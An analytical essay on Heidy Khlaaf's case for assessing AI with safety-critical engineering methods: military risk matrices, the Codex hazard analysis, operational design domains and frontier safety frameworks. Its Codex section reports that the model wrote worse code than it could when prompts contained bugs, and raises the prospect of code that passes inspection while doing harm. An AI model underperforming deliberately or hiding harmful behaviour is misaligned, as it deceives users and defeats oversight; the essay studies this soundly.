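# Heidy Khlaaf's case for assessing AI risk with safety-critical engineering

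## Safety engineering and the Codex hazard analysis, 2020 to 2022

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that developers should assess an AI system the way engineers assess an aircraft, for a stated use and against hazards they have searched for in advance. In her view, neither a general audit of a model nor its agreement with its makers' intentions can replace this assessment. Her argument draws on her earlier career and on a hazard analysis she led at OpenAI, and she presents it most fully in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023).

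Khlaaf's doctorate at University College London was in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. She then led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, according to her biography at the AI Now Institute, the AI policy research group where she is now chief AI scientist. In 2020 she co-wrote a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can verify. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the interview *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. She later directed the AI assurance team at the security firm Trail of Bits, which published the 2023 paper.

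### The vocabulary of safety engineering

In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people, the environment or property. A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe, as when a crop-spraying drone follows its flight plan across a busy footpath. Spraying over people is a hazard, which is a condition that can result in harm. The risk depends on how likely the hazard is and how severe the harm would be.

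Engineers also distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks. A manufacturer can run a thousand bearings until they seize, calculate the mean time between failures and plan around it. A systematic failure comes from the design and will recur until somebody changes it. For example, if two threads of a program can write to the same variable at the same moment, every copy of the program has that fault. Software failures are systematic, so running a thousand copies and counting breakdowns does little to predict the next one.

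A safety-critical project begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for a system's hazards, their causes and the measures that would reduce them. The team rates each hazard and decides how much risk to tolerate. Where a hazard exceeds that limit, engineers add a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, and give it a target called a safety integrity level, which concerns the probability that the function fails when needed. A shutdown that fails once in 1,000 demands, for example, has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. Software has no parts that wear out, so engineers can't measure its failure probability from wear. Khlaaf describes the accepted substitute as applying more rigorous development techniques for higher targets, under standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and DO-178C for aircraft software. The team then rates the hazards again.

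The common element in this work is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. AI companies began to adopt the format for their most capable models some years later.

### The military risk matrix

The rating scheme that OpenAI adapted comes from weapons procurement. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out an eight-step process. A programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses their risk, chooses mitigations, applies them, verifies that they work, has the proper authority accept the remaining risk, and monitors the system for the rest of its life.

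The assessment step uses a matrix of four severities and five frequencies. (A sixth frequency level, F, records hazards that designers have eliminated.)

| Frequency | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
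| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a military vehicle has a fuel line that can leak onto a hot engine. A fire could put three or more people in hospital, so the severity is Critical (2). The engineers expect such fires several times in the life of a vehicle, so the frequency is Probable (B). The combined code is 2B, and the risk level is High. They fit a valve that cuts the fuel when pressure drops, and now expect a fire only at some point in a vehicle's life. The frequency is now Occasional (C), so the code becomes 2C and the risk level Serious. Before anyone drives the vehicle, an official with the right authority must still accept the remaining risk, and a representative of the users must formally agree.

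An older edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, gives sample probabilities for the letters. Probable runs from one in ten down to one in a hundred, and Occasional from one in a hundred down to one in a thousand, so the valve has to make fires about ten times rarer to move the hazard from Probable to Occasional. It also includes a warning against multiplying the code's two parts into a single number. A rare, severe hazard and a common, mild one can get the same score, since two times six and three times four are both twelve.

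Mitigations are also ranked, starting with removing the hazard by design, then altering the design, adding engineered devices like the valve, providing warnings, and finally using signs, procedures and training. The Department of Defense tells programmes to avoid relying on that last group alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards.

The same document complicates applying the matrix to AI, because it rules out assessing software by severity and probability alone. The probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from past data. Engineers must instead assess how much control the software has over the hardware, on a five-level scale from full autonomy, with no chance for anyone to intervene, to no safety impact. That level and the severity together determine how much analysis and testing the code needs. Fully autonomous software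 that could cause a Critical accident requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing.

### Evaluating Codex before looking for hazards

Codex was a GPT language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. Programmers could send it requests through a programming interface (API) or use it through the GitHub Copilot assistant. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues describe how OpenAI assessed the risks of deploying Codex.

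Khlaaf and her co-authors evaluated what the model could do before analyzing its hazards, and conceded that this order may look counter-intuitive. A team working on a conventional system, such as a boiler or a braking system, can start with the hazards because it already has a fair idea of what the system does and how it fails. Nobody had that knowledge about language models, and the evaluation was meant to supply it.

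Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how hard a request Codex could handle. Existing measures did not suit this purpose because they describe the code produced. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and algorithmic complexity tracks how running time grows with the size of the input. The team instead borrowed attributes that engineers use for formal specifications. One was the request's level of abstraction. A low-level request spells out the structure of the code, while a high-level one states only an intent. The other attributes concerned the reasoning a task demands.

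The results showed that Codex's abilities were fairly limited. It did well with two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It could follow a simple rule, such as never dividing by zero, but failed on longer and less familiar specifications. It produced no correct solutions to problems that required concurrent processes to synchronise. It wrote useful boilerplate for machine-learning projects. It worked best on requests that fit inside one function or module, and could not handle a system-level specification, such as the requirements for an aircraft.

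These are expert descriptions, without scores. OpenAI measured a related weakness in the 2021 paper that introduced Codex: each further step in a written request cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, five extra steps would cut it at least thirtyfold. In one example, the model was given four numbers and had to add 3 to one, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. It left out one subtraction and multiplied only two of the numbers.

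### From capabilities to risk ratings

The hazard analysis then searched six sources: applications, alignment (how far the model's behaviour matches what users intend), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. To rate what they found, the team needed severity categories that fit a language model, since the military ones deal in injuries, environmental damage and dollars. They defined four kinds of loss:

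- direct harm, a broad class that runs from physical and psychological injury to the erosion of democratic structures;
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation;
- discriminatory harm;
- consequential error, where false information leads people or institutions into decisions that damage someone's quality of life. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count.

They wrote these losses into the four severity categories and dropped the dollar thresholds. The losses fit the categories only roughly. "Direct harm" is listed as Catastrophic alongside death, yet the examples of direct harm include abusive text that makes someone suffer. Discrimination counts as Critical if it may put multiple people in hospital, a test that few cases of biased code would meet. When Khlaaf reissued the table in 2023, she replaced hospitalisation with mental or physical harm.

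Three sample entries show the method at work. The Hazard Risk Index is the severity-and-frequency code.

| Hazard | Index before controls | Main controls | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps state actors or others build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E | Rate limits; limits on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias, for example by assuming binary gender | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, data curation | 2C |
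| Codex answers buggy code with more buggy code | 2B | Code-analysis tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C |

The weapons entry shows most clearly how the hazard analysis used the capability evaluation. Its severity rating is the worst available, and was reached by asking what people would do with the system and who would get hurt. Its frequency is rated Improbable (E) because the evaluation had found Codex unable to go beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. The entry also prescribes continuous evaluation, since a more capable model would invalidate the frequency rating. This is relevant to Khlaaf's later criticism of AI laboratories because she had used capability tests herself, as an input to a hazard analysis.

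The controls column is less convincing. It moves one hazard from 1E to 3E, which means the resulting weapon would be less deadly. A limit on requests might make misuse rarer, but it is hard to see how it would make the weapon less deadly. The other two hazards move from B to C, which would require a tenfold drop in frequency on the old sample figures. Khlaaf and colleagues had no measurement of such a drop, and they write that the size of any reduction is still an open question. They also used the matrix without the separate scale for software control that the military standard requires.

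Even if the controls work as described, neither 2B hazard becomes acceptable. Under the framework's decision rules, 2B means "stop operations and rectify immediately", and 2C means that upper management decides whether to accept the risk. The framework groups the codes in the same way as a sample matrix in *MIL-STD-882C*, and the only substantive change is who decides whether to accept an undesirable risk. In the military version, that is the managing activity, the government body buying the system from a contractor, while in the Codex version it is the management of the company that built the model.

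### The most pressing risks, and misalignment

Beyond the three sample entries, the team's list of urgent risks includes both technical and social ones. Codex could suggest insecure code, including for safety-critical systems. It could speed up the building of neural networks and so lower the cost of disinformation, deepfakes and surveillance. Programmers could come to trust it too much and miss details they would have caught when coding by hand, which the team calls "falling asleep at the wheel". The list also includes unclear liability for copied code, possible export controls, the displacement of some jobs and the energy such models consume. For choosing among mitigations, the team recommends the principle from British safety law that remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the safety gained against the cost.

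OpenAI's 2021 paper, which Khlaaf also co-wrote, contains a shorter hazard analysis that covers many of the same topics. It discusses risks by area in prose, without severity categories or risk codes. It puts over-reliance first among the risks and reports that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" covers misalignment in more depth than the 2022 version. It informally defines a system as misaligned if it can do what its users want but "chooses" not to, and as incompetent if it can't. This distinction can be tested. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could have, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model. The paper predicts that the problem will worsen as capabilities rise, and that a model trained on user approval might eventually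 write code that passes careful inspection but still does something harmful.

In the 2022 framework, the same behaviour is a single entry rated 2B. A cell in a risk matrix describes a hazard at one point in time, so the rating omits the finding that larger models did worse. Only repeated assessment could capture that trend. The framework also treats alignment as one of six sources of hazards, whereas Khlaaf denied in 2023 that alignment is a subset of safety.

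### What the framework left undone

Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses in their analysis. A human expert has to interpret and classify the model's outputs, which takes much effort. A single word in a prompt often determined whether Codex answered correctly, so the team could not be certain what the model could do. It could not always obtain numerical probabilities, and its published list of hazards is incomplete. The team calls for continued evaluation in specific contexts of use and in the real world, which tests of the model alone cannot provide.

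The AI Now Institute describes the framework as "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs", though it names no lab that adopted it. A year after publication, Khlaaf herself wrote that the six hazard sources were too general to lead an assessor to hazards systematically, and that it was unclear how anyone could apply the framework across the many uses of a general-purpose model. She proposed borrowing a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which states the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly.

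## The 2023 paper, its argument and its method

Khlaaf published *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* in March 2023, when companies were putting models such as GPT-3 and Claude into products and researchers were listing the harms these models might cause. She criticized the practice of auditing an AI system's general properties without first stating what the system is for. No frontier laboratory had yet published a policy tying safeguards to capability thresholds. The paper did not appear on the preprint server arXiv until June 2026, so it can look like a reply to such policies, though it predates them.

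### Requirements and safety

Khlaaf starts from a definition of value alignment that requires AI systems' goals and behaviour to reliably match human values. She compares it with the engineering definition of a system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intent. She reasons that needs and intentions are subjective human values, so value alignment is one kind of system requirement. Safety is separate because a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone.

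Her example is a pair of requirements for an automated car. The system requirement is that the car must move into the right lane for an upcoming turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. (Braking at that rate takes about 7 km/h off a vehicle's speed every second.) A car that makes its turn but forces a van to brake harder than that meets the system requirement and breaks the safety requirement. Engineers derive the safety requirement by asking what a lane change could do to other road users.

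The safety requirement is still a requirement, though, even if it comes from a hazard analysis and the other comes from the car's purpose. A car that obeys both is doing what its designers specified. Khlaaf anticipates part of this objection. She argues that even if developers write the prevention of harm into a system's values, they still need a risk assessment, because well-meant specifications also lead to harms that nobody has explored.

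She took her definition of alignment from Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, who quote it from a list of guidelines called the Asilomar AI Principles. The original concerns "highly autonomous" AI systems, and Khlaaf dropped those words. Brown and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A robot is aligned with a person, to within a tolerance ε, if for every state s

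best(s) − actual(s) ≤ ε.

Here best(s) is the highest expected total score for any behaviour starting from s, and actual(s) is the total score the robot's behaviour would get. The scores come from the person's values. A passer-by therefore counts only as far as that person cares about passers-by, which is Khlaaf's worry stated precisely.

### Unintended goals as hazards

Many alignment researchers already accept that alignment is not enough for safety. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends. Such a system may still fail through incompetence, and a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make it more dangerous. They take their definition of safety from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom Khlaaf also cites. *AI Alignment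 Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that agents trained for alignment can still produce harmful results collectively.

Khlaaf goes further and denies that alignment is a subset of safety. This is harder to defend because she treats alignment as specifying what people want, while much of the field studies systems that pursue something other than what people want. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

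Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a platform game called CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. They argue that such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

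Khlaaf cites this research as an example of alignment work, yet it fits her own account of safety. She counts harm as a safety concern whether it comes from the intent itself or from failures in the attempt to meet it, and an agent that runs past the coin has failed to meet the intent. She also warns that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, which is close to what Langosco and colleagues demonstrated. The Codex framework's list of hazard sources, which she refers assessors to as a preliminary breakdown, includes alignment.

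An assessor can therefore list a misaligned goal in a hazard analysis like any other hazard. Khlaaf's argument rules out accepting evidence of alignment as proof of safety, but few of these researchers would object to that. Khlaaf does differ from Anwar and colleagues on intended harm, which they leave out of their definition of safety. She would consider a surveillance system that works exactly as a repressive buyer wishes a safety problem.

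### Techniques borrowed from other fields

Khlaaf also argues that AI researchers have borrowed engineering methods without the conditions that make them work. One is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list a system's components, the ways each can fail and the consequences. It suits parts with measured failure rates, but software failures are systematic, and a system can cause harm when parts that all work interact. Khlaaf criticises a 2020 auditing framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues for overlooking this difference between hardware and software methods.

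Aviation regulators still include FMEA in their guidance. In *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to list how a machine-learning component can fail and how they would detect each failure, as one step in a wider system assessment. This is consistent with Khlaaf's position, since she accepts FMEA for component defects within a broader framework.

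Khlaaf and EASA differ more over how to quantify safety. Khlaaf calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. EASA suggests that applicants may estimate a failure rate from a model's expected error on new data, but it cautions that such errors are averages and concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging".

Security specialists use threat modelling to protect a system from attackers and other dangers in its environment, whereas safety engineers protect the environment from the system. A threat model could therefore miss a hazard that involves no attack, such as a medical chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose. Khlaaf also objects to DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats, because its scores are subjective and it rates individual vulnerabilities instead of examining the design. She would keep threat modelling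 as one part of a safety assessment, since an attack can lead to harm. Misuse calls for both kinds of analysis, because a person who asks a model for help in hurting someone is an adversary, but the victim is a third party and the model is undamaged.

In cybersecurity, "red teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and updating the model later. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" is a better name, meaning a search for unusual inputs that reveal unknown failures. She worries that the borrowed term suggests a rigour the exercise lacks. She had used it loosely herself in the Codex framework, which lists red teaming as a way to verify that controls on biased code work.

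Better-chosen methods would still leave a gap. Static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing give engineers confidence in ordinary software, but Khlaaf acknowledges that they do not carry over to machine-learning models and that equivalents are missing or unfinished. Her employer, Trail of Bits, was more optimistic in *We need a new way to measure AI security*, which announced both the paper and a new commercial assurance practice. It said that applicable techniques "already exist" and only need adapting.

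### The operational design domain

Khlaaf proposes that developers and auditors first describe the intended use of any AI system in an operational design domain (ODD), like those for automated cars, and then search for hazards within it. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. A company that wants to deploy a general-purpose model in several fields needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

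She was wrong to write that nobody had extended the idea beyond cars. EASA had consulted the public on its guidance in 2021, and that document defines an ODD for any AI-based system. Khlaaf's contribution was to connect the concept to a risk assessment for general-purpose models and to add categories for the people involved. Khlaaf lists five categories:

| Category | Examples | Lowest-level entries |
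|---|---|---|
| Application | Human health; law; security and defence | 17 |
| Users and agents | End user; data subject; person who corrects the model | 16 |
| Vector (where a hazard enters or spreads) | Training data; source code; programming interface | 17 |
| Protected characteristics | Race; disability; language | 19 |
| Assets | Computing power; data; money | 7 |

The categories cover hazards that a test of model performance would miss. In one of her sample entries, a worker who labels training data has to read hateful material about their own gender identity and suffers lasting mental distress, before the model has any users. In another, a calculation error gives an automated car an invalid speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control.

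Khlaaf tells assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider the hazards that arise from their interaction. She gives no total, but multiplying the entries (17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7) produces 614,992 combinations, or 36,176 for a single application. Reviewing those 36,176 at one minute each would take about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Many combinations are empty or overlap, and a sensible team would group them. But the list is a baseline that she encourages organisations to extend, and the entry about the car's speed limit uses "N/A" for the protected characteristic. Allowing that option throughout raises the count for one application to 38,080.

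The taxonomy also serves a different purpose from a driving ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD as a set of parameters with permitted ranges, plus the relations between them, such as how a car's speed limits its turning radius. A monitor can then check whether the system is still operating within those conditions. Khlaaf's categories mostly record who and what a hazard involves. "Race" and "training data" are useful prompts for finding hazards, but they set no limits on operation. A developer would still have to specify, for example, which cameras, clinics and skin types a medical classifier can handle.

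### A skin-cancer classifier

The paper's risk template contains one partly completed entry, for a neural network that looks for skin cancer in images. The hazard is a training set that doesn't properly represent some groups, and the trigger is use of the classifier on non-white skin. The five operational design domain (ODD) fields contain human health, end user, training data, race and data. The possible effect is a false negative, in which the classifier labels a cancer benign or misses it. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning Critical severity and Probable frequency.

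She left the cells for mitigations and the new rating blank, but her instructions explain how to fill them in. The team chooses actions that would lower the index, turns them into safety requirements, rates the hazard again and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains.

Suppose the classifier misses one in 20 cancers on dark skin, which counts as Probable under the military's sample figures. The developer retrains it with more images of dark skin. A new safety requirement forbids the classifier from reporting "benign" for any skin type nobody has tested it on. If misses fall to one in 200, the frequency becomes Occasional and the code becomes 2C.

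Under the Codex framework's decision rules, 2C is undesirable, so the team would have to continue. The first acceptable code for a Critical hazard is 2E, and Improbable (E) in US military practice generally means less than one in a million. Reaching that from one in 20 would require a 50,000-fold improvement, which is hardly realistic for a diagnostic test. A hospital would do better to ask how many cancers its dermatologists miss. The developer could also exclude dark-skinned patients from the ODD, but Khlaaf and colleagues had counted the denial of consequential services as a direct harm.

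Khlaaf concedes that tolerable risk is hard to set for machine-learning models because their failures are novel and unpredictable. She also leaves estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope, although half of every rating depends on it. In the invented example, suppose that dark-skinned patients have one in 20 of the cancers in the test set, and that the classifier misses one in 1,000 of the others. The overall miss rate is then about one in 290. The untreated classifier is therefore already rated 2C on average, but it is still 2B for dark-skinned patients. The field for protected characteristics is useful here because it prompts an assessor to look at that group separately.

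The frequency bands also vary. In another example, Khlaaf defines Occasional as one in ten to one in a thousand, a range that covers both Probable and Occasional on the military figures. On that scale, one miss in 20 and one in 200 get the same letter, so the retraining would not change the rating.

Severity is just as open to argument. A missed melanoma can kill, and Khlaaf's table lists death as Catastrophic. That would make the first rating 1B and the second 1C. The decision rules for 1C still require the developer to stop operations, whereas with a lower severity rating, management may accept the risk after the same improvement in the classifier.

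Khlaaf describes the index as the product of probability and severity, which makes it sound more exact than it is. A code such as 2B combines positions on two ordered scales, which can't be multiplied. The Codex framework's phrase "cross product" is better, if it means every pairing of a severity with a frequency.

### Uses that nobody listed

The most serious objection to the method is that nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance. The same chatbot may help with a tenancy dispute, a recipe and a database. Its developer may learn of some uses only after customers have invented them, so assessing each intended use will miss the unintended ones.

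Khlaaf replies that the number of applications is the reason to state a use, because it makes a general assessment intractable. She draws an analogy to type certification in aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first work out how to assess a model for every conceivable task.

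Incomplete descriptions are also normal in the fields that use ODDs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation, so testers aim to cover the essential scenarios in the design. Christensen and colleagues call defining an ODD for a complex system "extremely challenging" and propose building it afterwards from recorded data. Their method treats a new condition as inside the domain if it is close enough to recorded conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that developers of aviation AI lack guidance on writing ODDs, even though EASA's approach depends on them.

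This answers only part of the objection. A car in an unlisted situation is still driving, but a chatbot put to an unlisted use may be doing a different job, and its failure may harm different people. Khlaaf does not explain how a developer would notice that someone was using the model in a way that had not been assessed, or what the model should do then.

Her method works best for an organisation that adapts a model to one purpose. A hospital that builds a triage tool can describe who will use it and on whom, even if it had no part in training the model. A company that offers the same model to the public as an open-ended assistant cannot give a comparable description. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) partly addresses this problem for chatbots by having evaluators declare which responses they are judging and what they assume about the setting. The declaration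 limits what they can claim about the chatbot, but users can still ask it about anything else.

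## Capability thresholds and safety cases, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, six months after Khlaaf's paper came out, Anthropic published a policy that avoided the problem of listing a model's uses. The company would instead ask what the worst things were that a model could help anyone do. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By autumn 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frontier safety frameworks like these. All three companies have since revised theirs, and Longterm Wiki lists Anthropic's February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite.

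### How the first frameworks worked

In each framework, the developer named a dangerous ability, set the level at which that ability would become a serious threat, described how to test for it and tied safeguards to the result. Anthropic organised its safeguards into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stronger containment for more dangerous pathogens. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company would pause scaling or delay a release whenever its ability to scale up its models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding level.

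Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restates this as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company's models at the time had to meet the second level, ASL-2. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the abilities that would trigger ASL-3 were helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and carrying out AI research autonomously.

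OpenAI scored its models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the score was medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and planned to test its models often enough to notice when they were approaching one of these levels.

The case for this approach starts from the difficulty of listing every use of a model, which is also a problem for Khlaaf's method. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. A test of what the model is able to do can cover uses that nobody listed. Suppose a company fears that its model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If testers try hard to get that help and fail, and their result is sound, no customer can get it either,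 whatever they bought the model for. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument.

A second reason is that rare catastrophes leave no failure record to learn from. Buhl and colleagues, for illustration, define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more that a system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experience could never confirm that a system is below this limit. If 100 models each ran for ten years without such an event, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk per model was below about 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the limit. Developers can measure a model's abilities before release, so they use them as a proxy for risk.

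The proxy is imperfect, partly because a model may become more capable after release, when people build better tools around it. Buhl and colleagues therefore leave a margin for a year of such improvements. Inability arguments also do little to rule out harm from malfunction. The skin-cancer classifier in Khlaaf's 2023 example would pass every test for dangerous abilities and still miss cancers on dark skin, because the harm comes from something it cannot do.

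### Khlaaf's advice to the US government

Khlaaf had given regulators her alternative before Anthropic published its policy. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf argued that an audit should test a specific claim about a system and use benchmarks only as evidence for that claim. She wanted auditors to be independent and developers to state the conditions in which their systems were meant to work.

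Khlaaf recommended safety cases for critical uses, noting that US regulators already require them from makers of infusion pumps. She thought the process too rigorous for most other AI, and argued that each sector's existing rules should apply, with new rules for new harms such as discrimination in facial recognition. She opposed a general licence for AI because AI systems have no unique software components, so a licensing scheme would also cover ordinary software.

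Khlaaf also argued that legislatures and regulators must help decide how much risk is tolerable, because without legal thresholds the public implicitly accepts whatever thresholds the companies choose. This was a change from the Codex framework, which had let OpenAI's upper management accept an undesirable risk. For low-harm applications, she still left the decision to businesses.

Khlaaf's view of capability tests was closer to that of the AI laboratories than her later papers suggest. She again put capability evaluation before risk assessment, using benchmarks specific to the application. In *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, Brown and Khlaaf told the White House science office that the first step against AI threats to national security was to understand fully what these systems could do. They asked for public investment in systematic tests of cyber capabilities.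 They also considered large language models poorly suited to finding new software vulnerabilities. Later models have made that judgement out of date, which is a good reason to repeat such tests.

### The nuclear comparison

*How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, October 2023) accused AI companies of comparing AI's risks to nuclear risks while resisting nuclear-style regulation. Its main example was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had proposed a federal agency to license models above a capability threshold. He had also said that OpenAI's existing systems were not high-risk under the EU's planned AI Act, and that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply.

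Khlaaf wrote that nuclear regulators control every part of a plant, down to the concrete, because small failures can compound into a catastrophe. She cited the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. A race condition (a clash between two processes over shared data) had disabled an alarm system, and operators did not notice as power lines failed. Khlaaf reasoned that companies that cannot prevent discrimination or disinformation today are not ready to control larger harms that might come from the same technology.

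The blackout is good evidence that small faults can cascade through a tightly connected system. It doesn't show that biased or false outputs lead to catastrophe, and Khlaaf doesn't describe a chain of events by which they would. Her argument is stronger as a point about competence, since a developer that can't stop a model from producing abusive text has little reason to trust its controls on weapons advice.

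She also objected that physicists had already worked out the dangers of nuclear weapons in detail during the Manhattan Project, whereas nobody has a scientific account of how or when artificial general intelligence would emerge. This objection weakens the case for rules justified by a hypothetical future system, but it applies less to a threshold policy, under which a company tests an existing model for a specified ability.

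### Military uses outside the thresholds

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that attention to CBRN weapons had distracted policymakers from existing military uses of AI in intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They first criticized the use of computing power as a measure of danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Almost no existing model reached these thresholds, and developers had shown that they could match the abilities of large models with less computation. The reporting rules therefore did not apply to military users of existing models.

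This criticism applies more to the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, than to the laboratories' frameworks, which tie safeguards to measured abilities. Khlaaf and her co-authors also called debates over publishing model weights futile, because attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying a model. That goes too far, since one of the studies they cite, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", is about extracting only part of a model, which gives an attacker far less than the full weights would.

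Their own argument is that commercial models learn from personal information about civilians, which an army could also use to find and track people. They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help select targets, with many civilian deaths. They concede that none of these is a foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model). Their 2024 evidence on foundation models was mostly sales pitches and simulations. One pitch proposed using OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions, and in the simulations off-the-shelf models tended to escalate conflicts. By 2025 Khlaaf could cite press reports that Israeli forces were using foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.

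The paper's engineering argument is about traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, which military and safety-critical systems require. Developers of commercial models can't fully trace their training data or the work of the people who rate the models' answers, and an attacker could plant malicious examples in either. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data apart from commercial models. They add that a model built only for the military would still be inaccurate and open to data extraction.

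The laboratories test for CBRN misuse in advance because no record of it exists, so calling it "hypothetical" does not refute them. Khlaaf's own Codex analysis had rated help with weapons as catastrophic but improbable, and a hazard analysis can include both that risk and a targeting error. Her stronger point is that a list limited to the worst imaginable outcomes leaves out deadly uses that are already happening.

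### Safety cases for general-purpose models

By 2024 some developers and their advisers were adopting safety cases, a method from Khlaaf's field. Buhl and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that developers write one for each frontier model.

Making a safety case requires more of a company than following its own framework. A developer that shows its model stays below every threshold must still explain why models below those thresholds are safe enough. It must also revise the case after release, for example when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Khlaaf would agree with these requirements and with the proposal that outsiders review the case.

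Khlaaf holds that assessing a model without a stated use is intractable, but Buhl and colleagues write that a frontier safety case need not be limited to a single use, since the context will often be a general release in which many people use the model in open-ended ways. They concede that this makes assurance hard and that developers may have to write narrower cases for specific applications. They also limit their proposal to catastrophic risks, which leaves out most of the hazards in Khlaaf's 2023 examples.

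Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have long warned that safety cases can create false assurance. These are problems for Khlaaf too, since she recommends safety cases for critical systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, examined the same idea as specialists in critical systems who had helped to develop safety cases. They divide conventional safety engineering into eight steps:

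| Step | Example or purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, its sensors, the weather and the crew |
| 2. Set system requirements | The autopilot holds a chosen altitude |
| 3. Analyse hazards | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including new ones that the fixes create |
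| 6. Specify the system | Describe how the autopilot will work |
| 7. Build and verify it | Show that the software meets its specification and safety requirements |
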